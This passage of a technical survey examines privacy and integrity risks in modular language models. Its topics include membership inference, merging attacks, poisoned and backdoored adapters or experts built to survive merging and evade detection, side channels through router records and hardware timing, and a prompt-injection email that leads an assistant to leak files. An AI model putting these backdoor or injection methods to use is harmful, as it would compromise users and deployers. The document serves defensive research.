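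*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a later attack that uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Training on a text raises the probability of its correct tokens, even where another token remains more likely. The attack adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probability at these positions, relative to the base model, and divides the total by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at four positions are +0.6, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, the score is 1.0/0.2 = 5. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

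Ilić and colleagues used this attack to compare LoRA with fine-tuning all the weights on the same news articles. The table shows the share of training texts that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training texts.

| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
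| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA leaked much less, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The result also depended on the data. With LoRA, the attack identified 46.7% of the training texts from another news collection and 38.8% of the Python samples used to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter code model. Ilić and colleagues tried only one set of LoRA settings.

The attack is more useful when a larger share of the suspected texts were in the training data. If 500 of 1,000 code samples were, the attack would correctly flag about 194 and wrongly flag 5. If only 10 were, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 10, so most of the flagged samples would not have been in the training data.

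Other studies found that LoRA memorizes less. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports almost no copied text from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found less memorization than with full fine-tuning at similar usefulness. But both measured reproduced text, and an adapter that never reproduces a record may still reveal that the record was in its training data.

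These results are hard to apply to FlexOlmo. Each of its experts is much larger than a LoRA adapter and can memorize far more. But each expert also trains on 50 billion tokens, while Ilić and colleagues trained their models on only about 1.3 million tokens, with three passes over the data. They note that membership inference often fails on models trained on web-scale data. A hospital training an expert on few records would be closer to their experiments.

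A low success rate is also weak evidence that attacks nobody has tried yet would fail. The best earlier attack identified 15.8% of training texts on the news collection where Ilić and colleagues identified 46.7% under the same conditions. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trains a detector that also works on models with designs that were absent from its training. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies another source of evidence for attackers, the records of which experts the router chose in a mixture of experts.

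### When another contributor is the attacker

Merging modules can also make one contributor's data easier for another to obtain. In *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize personal details and then to refuse requests for them. Before merging, the models output at most 3.5% of 200 email addresses exactly. Merging each one with a malicious model raised this to between 41.5% and 76%. The attacker knew only the people's names and could only send prompts to the merged model. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) studies extraction and membership inference after a similar malicious contribution.

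Lu and colleagues made the models memorize the addresses on purpose, so the percentages don't indicate how much an ordinary module would leak. But the result shows that an owner can't rely on refusals, because another contributor can weaken them. Access control by module isn't vulnerable to this attack, because a module can't leak anything if the system never loads it.

FlexOlmo's drop from 1.6% to 0.7% suggests that merging hides some training data from people who can only send prompts, provided that whoever merges the modules is honest. This is one result from one dataset, and neither of the two studies of malicious mergers tests this case.

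### Training modules with differential privacy

Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy. At each training step, the usual method computes a separate gradient for each record, scales any gradient longer than a fixed limit C down to length C, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise in proportion to C. No record can then shift the sum by more than C, and the noise hides shifts of that size.

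This suits modular training because each owner can apply it without involving anyone else. As with PATE's student model, the guarantee also holds against people who inspect the weights, and merging the expert with others can't weaken it. If no record appears in more than one owner's data, the guarantee for all the experts together is as strong as the weakest individual one.

In FlexOlmo, however, training the expert privately would not be enough, because the owner also shares a router vector. This vector starts as an average over private documents with no added noise, so the formal guarantee fails even if every training step is private. The FlexOlmo paper does not discuss this problem. An owner could compute the starting vector from similar public documents or add suitable noise to the average. The classifier that selects documents for the optional router tuning is also trained on closed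 data and would need the same protection.

Ran and colleagues measured how much private training worsens the performance of Llama-2 with LoRA. The table shows their reported losses as increases in perplexity relative to ordinary LoRA training. Shi and colleagues did not measure the effect of private training in FlexOlmo.

| Privacy budget ε | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
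| 10 | 13% | 4% | 15% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 139% | 24% | 69% |

At all three settings, the best attack's AUC was between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing. By this measure, ε = 10 worked almost as well as ε = 0.1 and did far less damage to the model. But ε = 10 guarantees very little in the worst case, so a stronger attack may still succeed. Private training also took 7 to 31 times as long, and Ran and colleagues consider it impractical.

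They also tested two less demanding defences, neither of which guarantees protection. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95%, with little effect on the model's performance. Leaving two of the three feed-forward matrices without adapters lowered the AUC to between 0.62 and 0.65, but made the model moderately worse at medical questions.

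Private training may also make models harder to merge. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned a separate copy of the language model RoBERTa-Large for each of eight tasks, with ε = 4. The separate models averaged 80.6, while merging their weights by six different methods gave averages between 71.6 and 74.7.

Liu and colleagues explain the loss with an approximation. If w is one task's trained weights and w′ the merged weights, merging raises the loss on that task by about

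½ · λ · ‖w′ − w‖²,

where λ is the steepest curvature of the loss around w. Twice the distance therefore does four times the damage. They found that the noise in private training left models in more sharply curved regions and moved them farther from their common starting point. Their remedy adds a pull back toward the starting point and favours weights whose loss changes little when they are disturbed. It raised the averages to between 73.9 and 77.0 without weakening the privacy guarantee.

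Their tables do not include merged models trained without privacy, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from privacy and how much from merging, which also lowers accuracy. FlexOlmo keeps its experts side by side instead of averaging them, which may avoid some of the drop from merging, though noise could still disrupt how the experts work together.

*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with training a mixture of experts as a whole. Standard private training treats the model as one block, although every record changes the shared layers and only some records reach a given expert. The shared layers then dominate each record's gradient, so the limit on the gradient's length shrinks the expert's part too. The program also divides each expert's update by the size of the whole batch, so if 64 records are spread evenly over eight experts, each expert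 learns from 8 records but has its update divided by 64. An expert that receives few records gets as much noise as one that receives many.

Dm and colleagues use separate limits for the shared layers and the experts, and divide by the number of records an expert would receive if the load were even, because the actual number depends on private data. They also let each record train only one expert. Their method improved accuracy by up to 3.24 points over other private methods. FlexOlmo should suffer less from the first problem, since each owner freezes the shared layers and trains only one expert.

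Private training is also less flexible when one owner releases several versions of a module trained on the same records. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) shows that a privacy guarantee may not hold for a merged model that depends too strongly on the less private version, unless the merging method accounts for how the versions were trained.

### Poisoned modules

All these attacks take information out of a module. A malicious contributor can also use a module to put something harmful into the shared model. The most studied example is a backdoor, which lets the model work normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then makes it give an output the attacker chose.

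Security researchers call protection against this kind of influence integrity, which means that untrusted data can't affect what people rely on. Non-interference as Tiwari and colleagues define it covers only confidentiality, which means that secret data can't affect what unauthorized people see. The definition restricts the influence of closed domains but not of accessible ones. If A's adapter has a backdoor, an engineer who is allowed to use the adapter can get the attacker's output even though the system meets the definition.

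A strict integrity rule would not solve this, because it would forbid untrusted modules from affecting the output, which would make them useless. But non-interference limits who is exposed, since a backdoor in A's adapter can't affect engineers without access to A.

Early results suggested that merging might remove backdoors by diluting them. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed merging as a defence and found that it worked well against ordinary backdoors, but *BadMerging* (2024) presented backdoors designed to survive merging.

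Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found the same contrast in language models. They merged one malicious version of Llama-3-8B with two harmless ones, using four merging methods. An ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before merging and on none afterwards. A backdoor designed for merging still worked on 92% to 100% afterwards, including on tasks the attacker had not prepared for. Compared with a clean merger, accuracy on normal inputs stayed within about one point on the two harmless models' tasks and was 1.4 to 3.4 points lower on the attacker's task. Rewording the inputs, checking tokens as the model produced them, and pruning the model with further training did not stop the attack.

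Poisoned adapters can be similarly hard to notice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an earlier attack that merges a poisoned adapter with a useful one. Accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, so a developer who tested only that task would see nothing wrong. The harm is harder to judge for one of the models because it refused only 0% to 2% of harmful requests before the merge.

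Mixture-of-experts models are also vulnerable to backdoors. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) reports attacks that succeed at a high rate while preserving normal performance, and *BadMoE* (2025) describes backdoors in experts that ordinary tasks seldom use. FlexOlmo raises another concern because each contributor supplies its own router vector, which influences how often the router picks that contributor's expert. A developer can measure that frequency on public text before accepting the expert. Contributions can also do harm without a trigger. *Among Us* (2026) studies groups of cooperating models in which some are trained to give wrong or unsafe answers, and ways to reduce the influence of those models.

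### Detecting poisoned adapters

A developer can look for a backdoor by testing how an adapter behaves or by examining its weights. Behavioural tests work only if some of the test inputs resemble the unknown trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) therefore also examined the size of an adapter's corrections to each part of the model. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, simple size statistics separated all the poisoned adapters tested from all the clean ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also separated the two perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, without running the models.

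These results are promising for screening large collections of adapters. But the second study leaves attackers who try to avoid detection to future work, and the perfect results may not hold against them. Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows the risk, because merging also looked like a complete defence until someone designed a backdoor to survive it. These tests also don't cover full-size experts. A developer could subtract the public expert's weights from a contributed expert's and examine the difference in the same way, but the method would need new tests.

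Other defences try to make a suspect module safe to use. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) adjusts the model's internal vectors while the model generates text, without changing the adapter's weights. In tests on three models, attacks succeeded less often on average against this method than against further fine-tuning, pruning or another training method. Preparing it for an eight-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) subtracts an estimate of the weight changes a backdoor makes, and reports that this helps even when the developer doesn't know what the threat is.

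### Tracing and removing a poisoned module

Separate modules help most after someone has noticed a harmful answer. Suppose an engineer's assistant used the adapters for repositories A, C and D and suggested code with a deliberate security flaw. The company can rerun the prompt three times, switching off a different adapter each time. If the flawed code is still likely without A's or D's adapter but unlikely without C's, then C's adapter is the probable source. An ordinary model trained on all the repositories has no adapters to switch off, so the company might have to retrain it without each suspected repository in turn.

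The test can mislead when modules act together. If two adapters contain the same backdoor, switching off either one alone changes little, so the company would also have to test modules in pairs. Switching off an expert in a mixture of experts can also change which other experts the router selects. The company needs a record of which version of each module contributed to an answer, or it may test the wrong version if the contributor has since replaced the module.

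Once the company knows the source, it can delete the module. In FlexOlmo without router tuning, this removes the contributor's influence exactly. The news withdrawal test suggests that deletion would hardly affect unrelated abilities, but Shi and colleagues removed a harmless expert in that test. They did not test recovery from a poisoned one.

Removing a module works less well in designs that mix modules into shared weights. In BAR, part of a backdoor could remain in the averaged attention layers after the developer deletes the expert that introduced it. To remove one adapter after merging several into one, a developer would have to rebuild the merged adapter from the others.

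Deleting a module also does not undo the effects of its past answers. Engineers may have saved its flawed code in other repositories, and the adapters for those repositories will learn from that code at the next update. The company therefore also has to trace the module's past answers and retrain any adapter that learned from them.

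## Attack studies of routing, batching and hardware

The attacks on shared modules described so far use a model's answers or its weights. When a model runs only some of its modules, an attacker can also learn from which modules ran, how long they took and how one user's request affected another's. Tiwari and colleagues' definition of non-interference covers only the probabilities of outputs for a given policy and query, so a system can satisfy it and still leak information in these ways.

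In a mixture of experts, the router chooses experts based on the text. If two experts mostly handle drug names, someone who can tell that both are active can guess, without seeing the prompt or the answer, that the prompt mentions a drug.

Most studies of such leaks examine how one user's input can reach another party. Separate modules do not prevent this. Records of the router's choices can also reveal training data, which modular access control is meant to protect.

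### Rebuilding text from expert choices

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how much text an attacker could rebuild from the router's choices alone. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 100 million tokens of web text in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded which experts the model used for each token in each layer. They then trained a second network to predict the tokens from these records. It predicted 91.2% of tokens in new passages correctly. A simpler network that saw only one token's record at a time got 63.1%, so the choices for neighbouring tokens help a good deal in identifying a token.

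A short calculation shows why this is possible. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or at most 15.1 bits of information. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so 17.6 bits are enough to identify any of them. One layer falls slightly short, but the model has 24, which raises the limit to 363 bits per token. The real amount is much lower because some combinations are far more common than others and the layers' choices are related. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that accounting for the uneven combinations alone lowers the limit to 206 bits.

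The attacker in this study has a complete record of expert choices from all 24 layers and can collect training examples from the same kind of model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with fewer layers, and their main results do not cover long texts. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random ones made the reconstruction worse but did not prevent it. A company could expose these records by running part of a model on someone else's computers, or by logging expert use to monitor its servers.

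The total number of tokens that each expert receives can also reveal information about the input. In *CipherGenome*, Yang and Liu (2026) studied a mixture of experts that reads DNA sequences. From these totals, they could identify a sequence's source among 16 groups of organisms with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A rented server that runs an expert also receives the internal vectors. From these, an attacker running one expert in the first layer recovered 99.8% of the DNA tokens sent to it.

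### Inferring expert choices from hardware

An attacker without access to records may be able to infer the routing choices from the hardware. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model. On a CPU, the program shares a processor core and a software library with the model. On a GPU, it also needs access to the performance counters, which report how busy the chip is. Ding and colleagues inferred expert use from these counters and from small delays in access to shared memory and caches.

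The model processes a whole prompt at once, so the attacker sees only how many of the prompt's tokens each expert handled. These counts are enough to infer particular facts. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,000 synthetic health prompts and tested whether it could identify which of 116 illnesses appeared in each of 2,000 others. Random guessing would succeed 0.9% of the time. The table gives results for expert counts recorded directly from the software, which avoids hardware measurement errors.

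| Prompts | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 64 experts per layer | Qwen1.5-MoE, 60 experts | TinyMixtral, 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, freely worded | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long, freely worded | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| Short, from a known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| From a template not used in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |

With hardware measurements, the attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite still identified the illness in 99.8% of short prompts. This is the study's headline figure, but the prompts came from a known template, so it doesn't measure the success rate for ordinary conversation. TinyMixtral leaked much less, probably because it has few experts, although it also has fewer layers.

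The model writes its answer one token at a time, so the attacker can see which experts ran for each token and try to rebuild the text word for word. On one set of answers, the attack recovered 92.8% of tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. It relied on training examples similar to the answers being recovered. When the attacker had direct records of which experts ran, training only on medical answers reduced accuracy on this set from 93.6% to 67.8%.

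Other users' work also makes the attack less accurate. With three other copies of the model running, Ding and colleagues identified 81.4% of active experts on the CPU, down from 99.2%, and 68.3% on the GPU, down from 94.3%. A commercial service that processes many customers' prompts in one batch would also mix their expert counts, which should make a single prompt harder to pick out.

Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found another source of timing differences in some Intel processors, which have a built-in unit for multiplying matrices that powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 processor cycles if the unit was just used and up to 20,000 if it has been idle for longer. A program on the same core can therefore time its own multiplications to find out how recently the model used the unit.

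Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a small model that sends each input to one of two experts, each a stack of Transformer layers. The larger expert had 24 layers, and they varied the size of the smaller one. They identified the active expert with 100% accuracy when the two differed by at least 8 layers. Accuracy fell to 82% with a difference of 4 layers, 69% with 3, and 46% with 2, which is no better than guessing.

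The paper compares this design with Mixtral, a widely used mixture of experts. But Mixtral's experts are single feed-forward layers of equal size, and the results suggest that the attack would fail on experts that take equally long to run. The attack is more relevant to systems whose modules vary greatly in size, such as FlexMoRE. However, FlexMoRE's modules differ in width rather than depth, and nobody has tried the attack on them.

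The same timing differences can reveal training data. In another test, a 24-layer Transformer stopped after layer 12 whenever it was confident enough. Models tend to be more confident on texts they were trained on, so an early stop suggests that a text was in the training data. Kalyanapu and colleagues identified 78% of training texts and wrongly flagged 16% of other texts by timing only their own program.

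### Sharing a batch with an attacker

A server can also leak one user's prompt through another user's answer. This can happen with expert-choice routing, where each expert chooses tokens instead of each token choosing experts. Every expert takes the K tokens in the batch that score highest for it, with

K = B · L · γ / N,

where B is the number of texts in the batch, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. With 32 texts of 40 tokens, 8 experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 160 tokens. A token that no expert takes skips the layer, so whether it gets a place depends on everyone else's tokens.

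In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exploited ties for an expert's last place to test guesses at a victim's text. The attacker fills the expert's other places and submits a guess. If the guess is right, the attacker's token and the victim's have equal scores, so their order in the batch determines which gets the last place. A wrong guess gives them different scores, and the same token gets the place in either order. To test the guess, the attacker swaps the order and checks whether their own answer changes.

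The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, one character at a time, with about 100 queries for each. But the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its router to expert choice, rounded the router's numbers to produce ties, and limited the guesses to 27 symbols. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's text processed repeatedly.

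The method also required working out a token's possible paths through the experts. D layers of N experts give 2^(DN) paths, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and 2²⁵⁶ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues called the attack infeasible against real systems at the time, though they expected others to improve it. The attack doesn't apply to routers that choose each token's experts independently of the rest of the batch.

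Expert-choice routing also breaks an assumption behind Tiwari and colleagues' definition, that the output depends only on the training data, the policy and the query.

Shared caches create a similar problem in models of any design. Many servers store intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The first token then arrives sooner, so the sender can infer that someone recently used that opening. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the time difference grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared opening, and also depends on the hardware. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that the server loses the efficiency gained from sharing.

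### Router records and training data

*When Routing Reveals Membership* tests whether router records help an attacker find out what a model was fine-tuned on. The attacker can query the fine-tuned model and see the probability it gives each token and how heavily each text used each expert. The attacker also has the public base model, and fine-tunes copies of it on similar texts to learn how training texts differ from others.

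The researchers tested three models on scientific papers, GitHub code and Wikipedia. With up to 1% of other texts flagged by mistake, the attack identified 67% to 94% of the training texts from the output probabilities alone. Adding router records raised this by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and data. The largest gain was on code, from 67.3% to 76.6%. Records of which experts ran, without the router's exact scores, helped about as much.

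Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not help the owner. On scientific papers, router records added 9.0 points with a frozen router and 8.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the internal vectors that reach the router, so even a frozen router makes slightly different choices for texts the model has learned. With LoRA, the records added only 3.1 points, but the output probabilities alone identified 92.3% of training texts.

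Router records therefore added a modest amount to an attack that was already strong. Without output probabilities, the router's view of the internal vectors separated training texts from others with an AUC of only 0.66 after two passes over the data. The records matter most when an owner hides the output probabilities but lets others see logs of expert use. A hospital that contributes an expert to FlexOlmo should probably ask who can read such logs, although the study did not test independently trained experts.

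Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, inferred which experts a model had relied on for its private fine-tuning data. They let the fine-tuned model write text without a prompt, selected the passages that looked most like memorized training text, and recorded which experts the model used for them. This does not reveal the data itself, but it could help an attacker choose a rarely used expert in which to hide a backdoor.

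### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to withhold router records when nobody outside the server needs them. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting these records as carefully as the text itself. Withholding them does not stop attackers who infer from the hardware which experts are in use, so Ding and colleagues also suggest restricting access to performance counters, precise timers and certain memory functions.

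If other people need the records, a company can make them less precise, but this also makes them less useful. Yang and Liu instead hide the number of tokens sent to each expert by adding dummy tokens. If four experts receive 5, 3, 9 and 7 tokens, the system sends 9 to each, so an observer learns only the highest number. The four experts then process 36 tokens instead of 24.

| Defence | Effect | Cost |
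|---|---|---|
| Add strong noise to router records (*When Routing Reveals Membership*) | Extra training texts identified fall from 8.4 to 1.6 points | Correlation with true expert use falls from 1 to 0.59 |
| Pad token counts to the highest in each layer (Yang and Liu) | Identification of the organism falls from 54.9% to 8.9% | 20% more time on a system that already encrypts its data |
| Keep the matrix unit fully powered (Kalyanapu and colleagues) | Removes the delays from powering up | Up to 12% more power |
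| Keep the matrix unit in its deepest power-saving state | Makes the delay the same every time | 35% more running time |
| Run all 16 experts when only 2 are needed | Hides which experts the input required | Up to 8 times the running time |

Resetting the matrix unit whenever the processor switches between programs protects it with less overhead. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured less than 2% extra power and running time with fewer than ten switches per second, but up to 30% more running time with a thousand. Lenovo has also released a firmware update against the most serious versions of the attack.

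Yona and colleagues recommend preventing attacks through shared batches by making each user's result independent of other users' tokens. A server can do this by giving each user a separate batch, which leaves hardware idle when batches are small, or by using a router that considers each token on its own. They also suggest randomizing the order of the batch or the experts' capacity, which would disrupt the precise ties that the attack needs. They did not measure how well these defenses work or how much they reduce performance. Random routing could send tokens to less suitable experts and make answers worse.

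Differential privacy helps protect training data but not prompts. Kalyanapu and colleagues say that it doesn't work against their attack, which is correct for inferring which expert a prompt used. But if an owner trains all the weights with differential privacy, the formal bound also covers what timing and router records reveal about the training data, because those records depend on the data only through the weights.

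### Modules chosen by access policy

The studies of expert selection all use routers that choose experts based on the text. In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, the surrounding system instead chooses adapters based only on the user's permissions. None of the attack studies tests such a system, but one can infer from the design what would still leak.

An observer who sees that adapters A and C are active learns that the user may read repositories A and C. With twenty repositories, this is at most 20 bits of information, and it stays the same for every prompt until the policy changes. The choice of adapters doesn't depend on what the user typed, so the method that rebuilt text from gpt-oss-20b could not recover the prompt from it. The choice doesn't depend on the adapters' weights either, so an observer can't use records of it to learn about individual training files.

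The policy itself may be sensitive, for instance if it shows who is working on a secret project. Measurements from two studies of ordinary services, neither of which involved an attack, suggest that timing could reveal it. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) reports that loading a rank-64 adapter for Llama-2 7B into GPU memory takes 28 to 45 milliseconds. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that an image service took 23.6 seconds for requests without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one.

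An engineer with access to A might learn from the loading delay whether a colleague had recently used A's adapter. The company could avoid this by keeping every adapter in memory. Twenty rank-64 adapters, at slightly over 100 megabytes each, would need a little more than 2 gigabytes.

Designs that combine permissions with routing fall between these cases. Tiwari and colleagues' gate-pairwise method picks the most relevant of the permitted adapters, so its choices reveal something about the subject. Choosing 3 adapters out of 20 allows 1,140 combinations, or about 10 bits per choice. That could be enough to identify the project an engineer is working on, but it is far too little to rebuild a page of code. SEQR chooses adapters using the model's internal vectors and could reveal more, especially if it chooses again for every token.

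FlexOlmo is closest to the models in the attack studies because its router chooses experts for every token in every layer. Picking 4 of 8 experts gives at most 6.1 bits per layer, compared with 15.1 for gpt-oss-20b. But each owner trains an expert on a distinct body of data, so each choice may indicate the subject of the text more clearly. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Where routing depends on the text, the company should restrict the logs as strictly as the prompts and modules behind them. A log of the code assistant's choices between A and C contains traces of the prompt and possibly of both repositories. Staff who are not allowed to read A should therefore not be able to read that log, even if the assistant never gives them answers based on A.

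A company can also separate the modules physically. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) keeps users clearly separated by running the base model and one private adapter in each hardware-protected virtual machine. An eight-billion-parameter model took about 11 seconds per request this way on a CPU, compared with 0.4 seconds on a protected GPU. The hardware can prove which software is running, but this does not limit leaks through timing or network traffic. Kalyanapu and colleagues still observed the matrix unit's delays from inside SGX, an earlier Intel system for protected computation.

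## Comparisons with methods that do not separate the weights

The code assistant needs adapters and secure routing only because the company trains on restricted repositories. The company could instead train on public code alone and leave the restricted repositories on its file servers. When an engineer asks for help, a search program finds the most relevant files that the engineer is allowed to read and copies them into the prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is a serious alternative to modular training because ordinary file permissions control which files can enter the prompt.

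### The case for retrieval

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, make the case with a definition of non-interference for groups of users. Each document carries a list of the users who may read it, and D_U is the set of documents that every member of a group U may read. A retrieval system computes

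g(x, D_U),

where x is the query and g is a model trained only on public data. Nothing outside D_U enters the calculation, so the condition holds.

The definition uses groups because several people may see one output. If Alice and Bob write a report together, the assistant may use only documents that both can read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) describes an attack on assistants that check only Alice's permissions. Bob sends Alice an email with hidden instructions. While drafting her reply, the assistant retrieves files that Bob cannot read and encodes their contents in the text. The attack can succeed even if Alice reads the draft before sending it. A modular assistant drafting a reply to Bob should likewise load only the adapters that both Alice and Bob may use.

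Retrieval also handles changes easily. If the company moves a file to a more restricted repository, the next search applies the new permission, whereas an adapter trained on the file needs retraining. A retrieval system can also list the documents it used, while a modular system can usually identify only the domains.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested retrieval with GPT-3 on scientific articles, treating authors as users with access to their own work. The model predicted the rest of an abstract from its first 10%. Retrieving from the authors' other articles lowered perplexity from 10.9 to 9.7 on journal articles and from 12.6 to 10.6 on preprints. Perplexity fell further when the system could also search the article whose abstract it was predicting, which made the task easier.

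Fine-tuning GPT-3 on all the articles gave perplexities of 10.6 and 13.9, so on preprints it was worse than no fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was probably weak, since fine-tuned models clearly outperformed the public model in Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit experiment. For each of 50 abstracts, Wutschitz and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model on the documents open to the article's authors. Retrieval from the same documents did about as well as these separate models on journal articles (8.4 against 8.5) and better on preprints (8.5 against 10.6).

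### Retrieval and training on private data

Tiwari and colleagues agree that retrieval can mostly rely on existing access controls, but they argue that training serves different purposes. A few retrieved passages can answer a specific question, but training is better suited to learning a writing style, a field's terminology or knowledge spread over more documents than fit in a prompt. Longer prompts also make every query more expensive, and the search model may itself need training on private data. For some tasks, such as classifying images, it is unclear how retrieval would help.

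In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument on private code from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. They used 120,000 C++ files both for fine-tuning and as a searchable collection. Six models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters predicted the next line of code from the 20 lines before it. The best search method was BM25, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows averages over the six models. Edit similarity gives partial credit for a line that is nearly right.

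| Method | Exactly correct lines | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 24.8% | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% | 73.5 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 53.8% | 74.4 |
| Both | 57.4% | 76.9 |

Retrieval scored clearly higher than fine-tuning on exact matches but only slightly higher on similarity. This may be because a large codebase contains many near-copies, which a model can reproduce once it sees them. Combining the two methods worked best, which supports Tiwari and colleagues' claim that they are complementary. But fine-tuning added only 3.7 points to the best retrieval method, and the choice of search method mattered more. With CodeBERT, an older neural model, retrieval did slightly worse than no retrieval.

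The two methods also have different drawbacks. Fine-tuning took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight GPUs, while building the BM25 index took two minutes. But adding five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average prompt from 246 tokens to about 2,500 and cut processing speed by 78%. Fine-tuning did not slow the models down, but it damaged their general ability. Their average score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%.

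Wang and colleagues compared the two methods' accuracy and cost but not their leakage, and both methods could draw on all 120,000 files. An engineer with access to only a few repositories would probably gain less from either method. The results also don't show how much a permitted adapter would add to permitted retrieval, although a company could combine the two without losing non-interference.

In such a system, BM25 can leak in the same way as the word-based selection in Branch-Train-MiX if it counts words in closed repositories. Suppose an engineer may read A and C but not B, and searches for "ledger invoice". In A and C together, 10 files contain "ledger" and 20 contain "invoice", so a file with only "ledger" ranks above an otherwise similar file with only "invoice". If the program also counts words in B, where 100 files contain "ledger" and none contain "invoice", the file with "invoice"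 ranks higher. The closed repository has changed the prompt, although the prompt contains none of its files. The remedy is again to count words only in public code, or in files the engineer may read.

Retrieval also did better than LoRA training in a test of factual recall. In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about 103,638 emails from the energy company Enron. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, either through retrieval or by training a LoRA adapter on them, and then asked the same questions in different words. With 20,000 pairs, retrieval gave 93% correct answers, the best adapter gave 75%, and three of the larger adapters gave 8% or less.

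This was an easy test for retrieval, because the system only had to find a reworded version of the question with its answer attached. When the system had to search the emails themselves, BM25 placed the right email among the top five for 87.5% of questions, and the same Llama model answered 72.1% correctly. Ryan and colleagues did not train adapters on whole emails, so it is unclear which method would do better on that task.

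### Copying the retrieved text

Retrieval places the original text in the prompt, so a user can often get the model to repeat it. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks, each with 200 queries, that combine a search query with an instruction to copy the retrieved passages. On a collection of company emails, the most successful attack extracted 88.3% of the maximum number of passages that 200 queries could return when the system used Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% when it used DeepSeek-V3. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more.

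These attacks do little harm in the code assistant, where the system retrieves only files the engineer is already allowed to open. Zhang and colleagues studied systems without separate permissions for each user, in which the owner wants to answer questions from a collection without revealing the collection itself. The hospital that contributes an expert to FlexOlmo is in a similar position. Retrieval would put its patient records into prompts, whereas attackers could extract only 1.6% of documents from the FlexOlmo mathematics expert. The two percentages measure different things, but the hospital has good reason to prefer a trained module, ideally one trained with differential privacy.

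The permission check should also be an ordinary program. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to help enforce access rules during retrieval. The system reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data. Such a system may catch a mislabeled sensitive document, but it can't replace an exact check of the user's permissions.

### Training for people who share access

A company can also fine-tune an ordinary model and restrict who uses it. In Bhatt and colleagues' approach, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. This prevents unauthorized leaks, but adding documents can reduce the number of people who may use the model.

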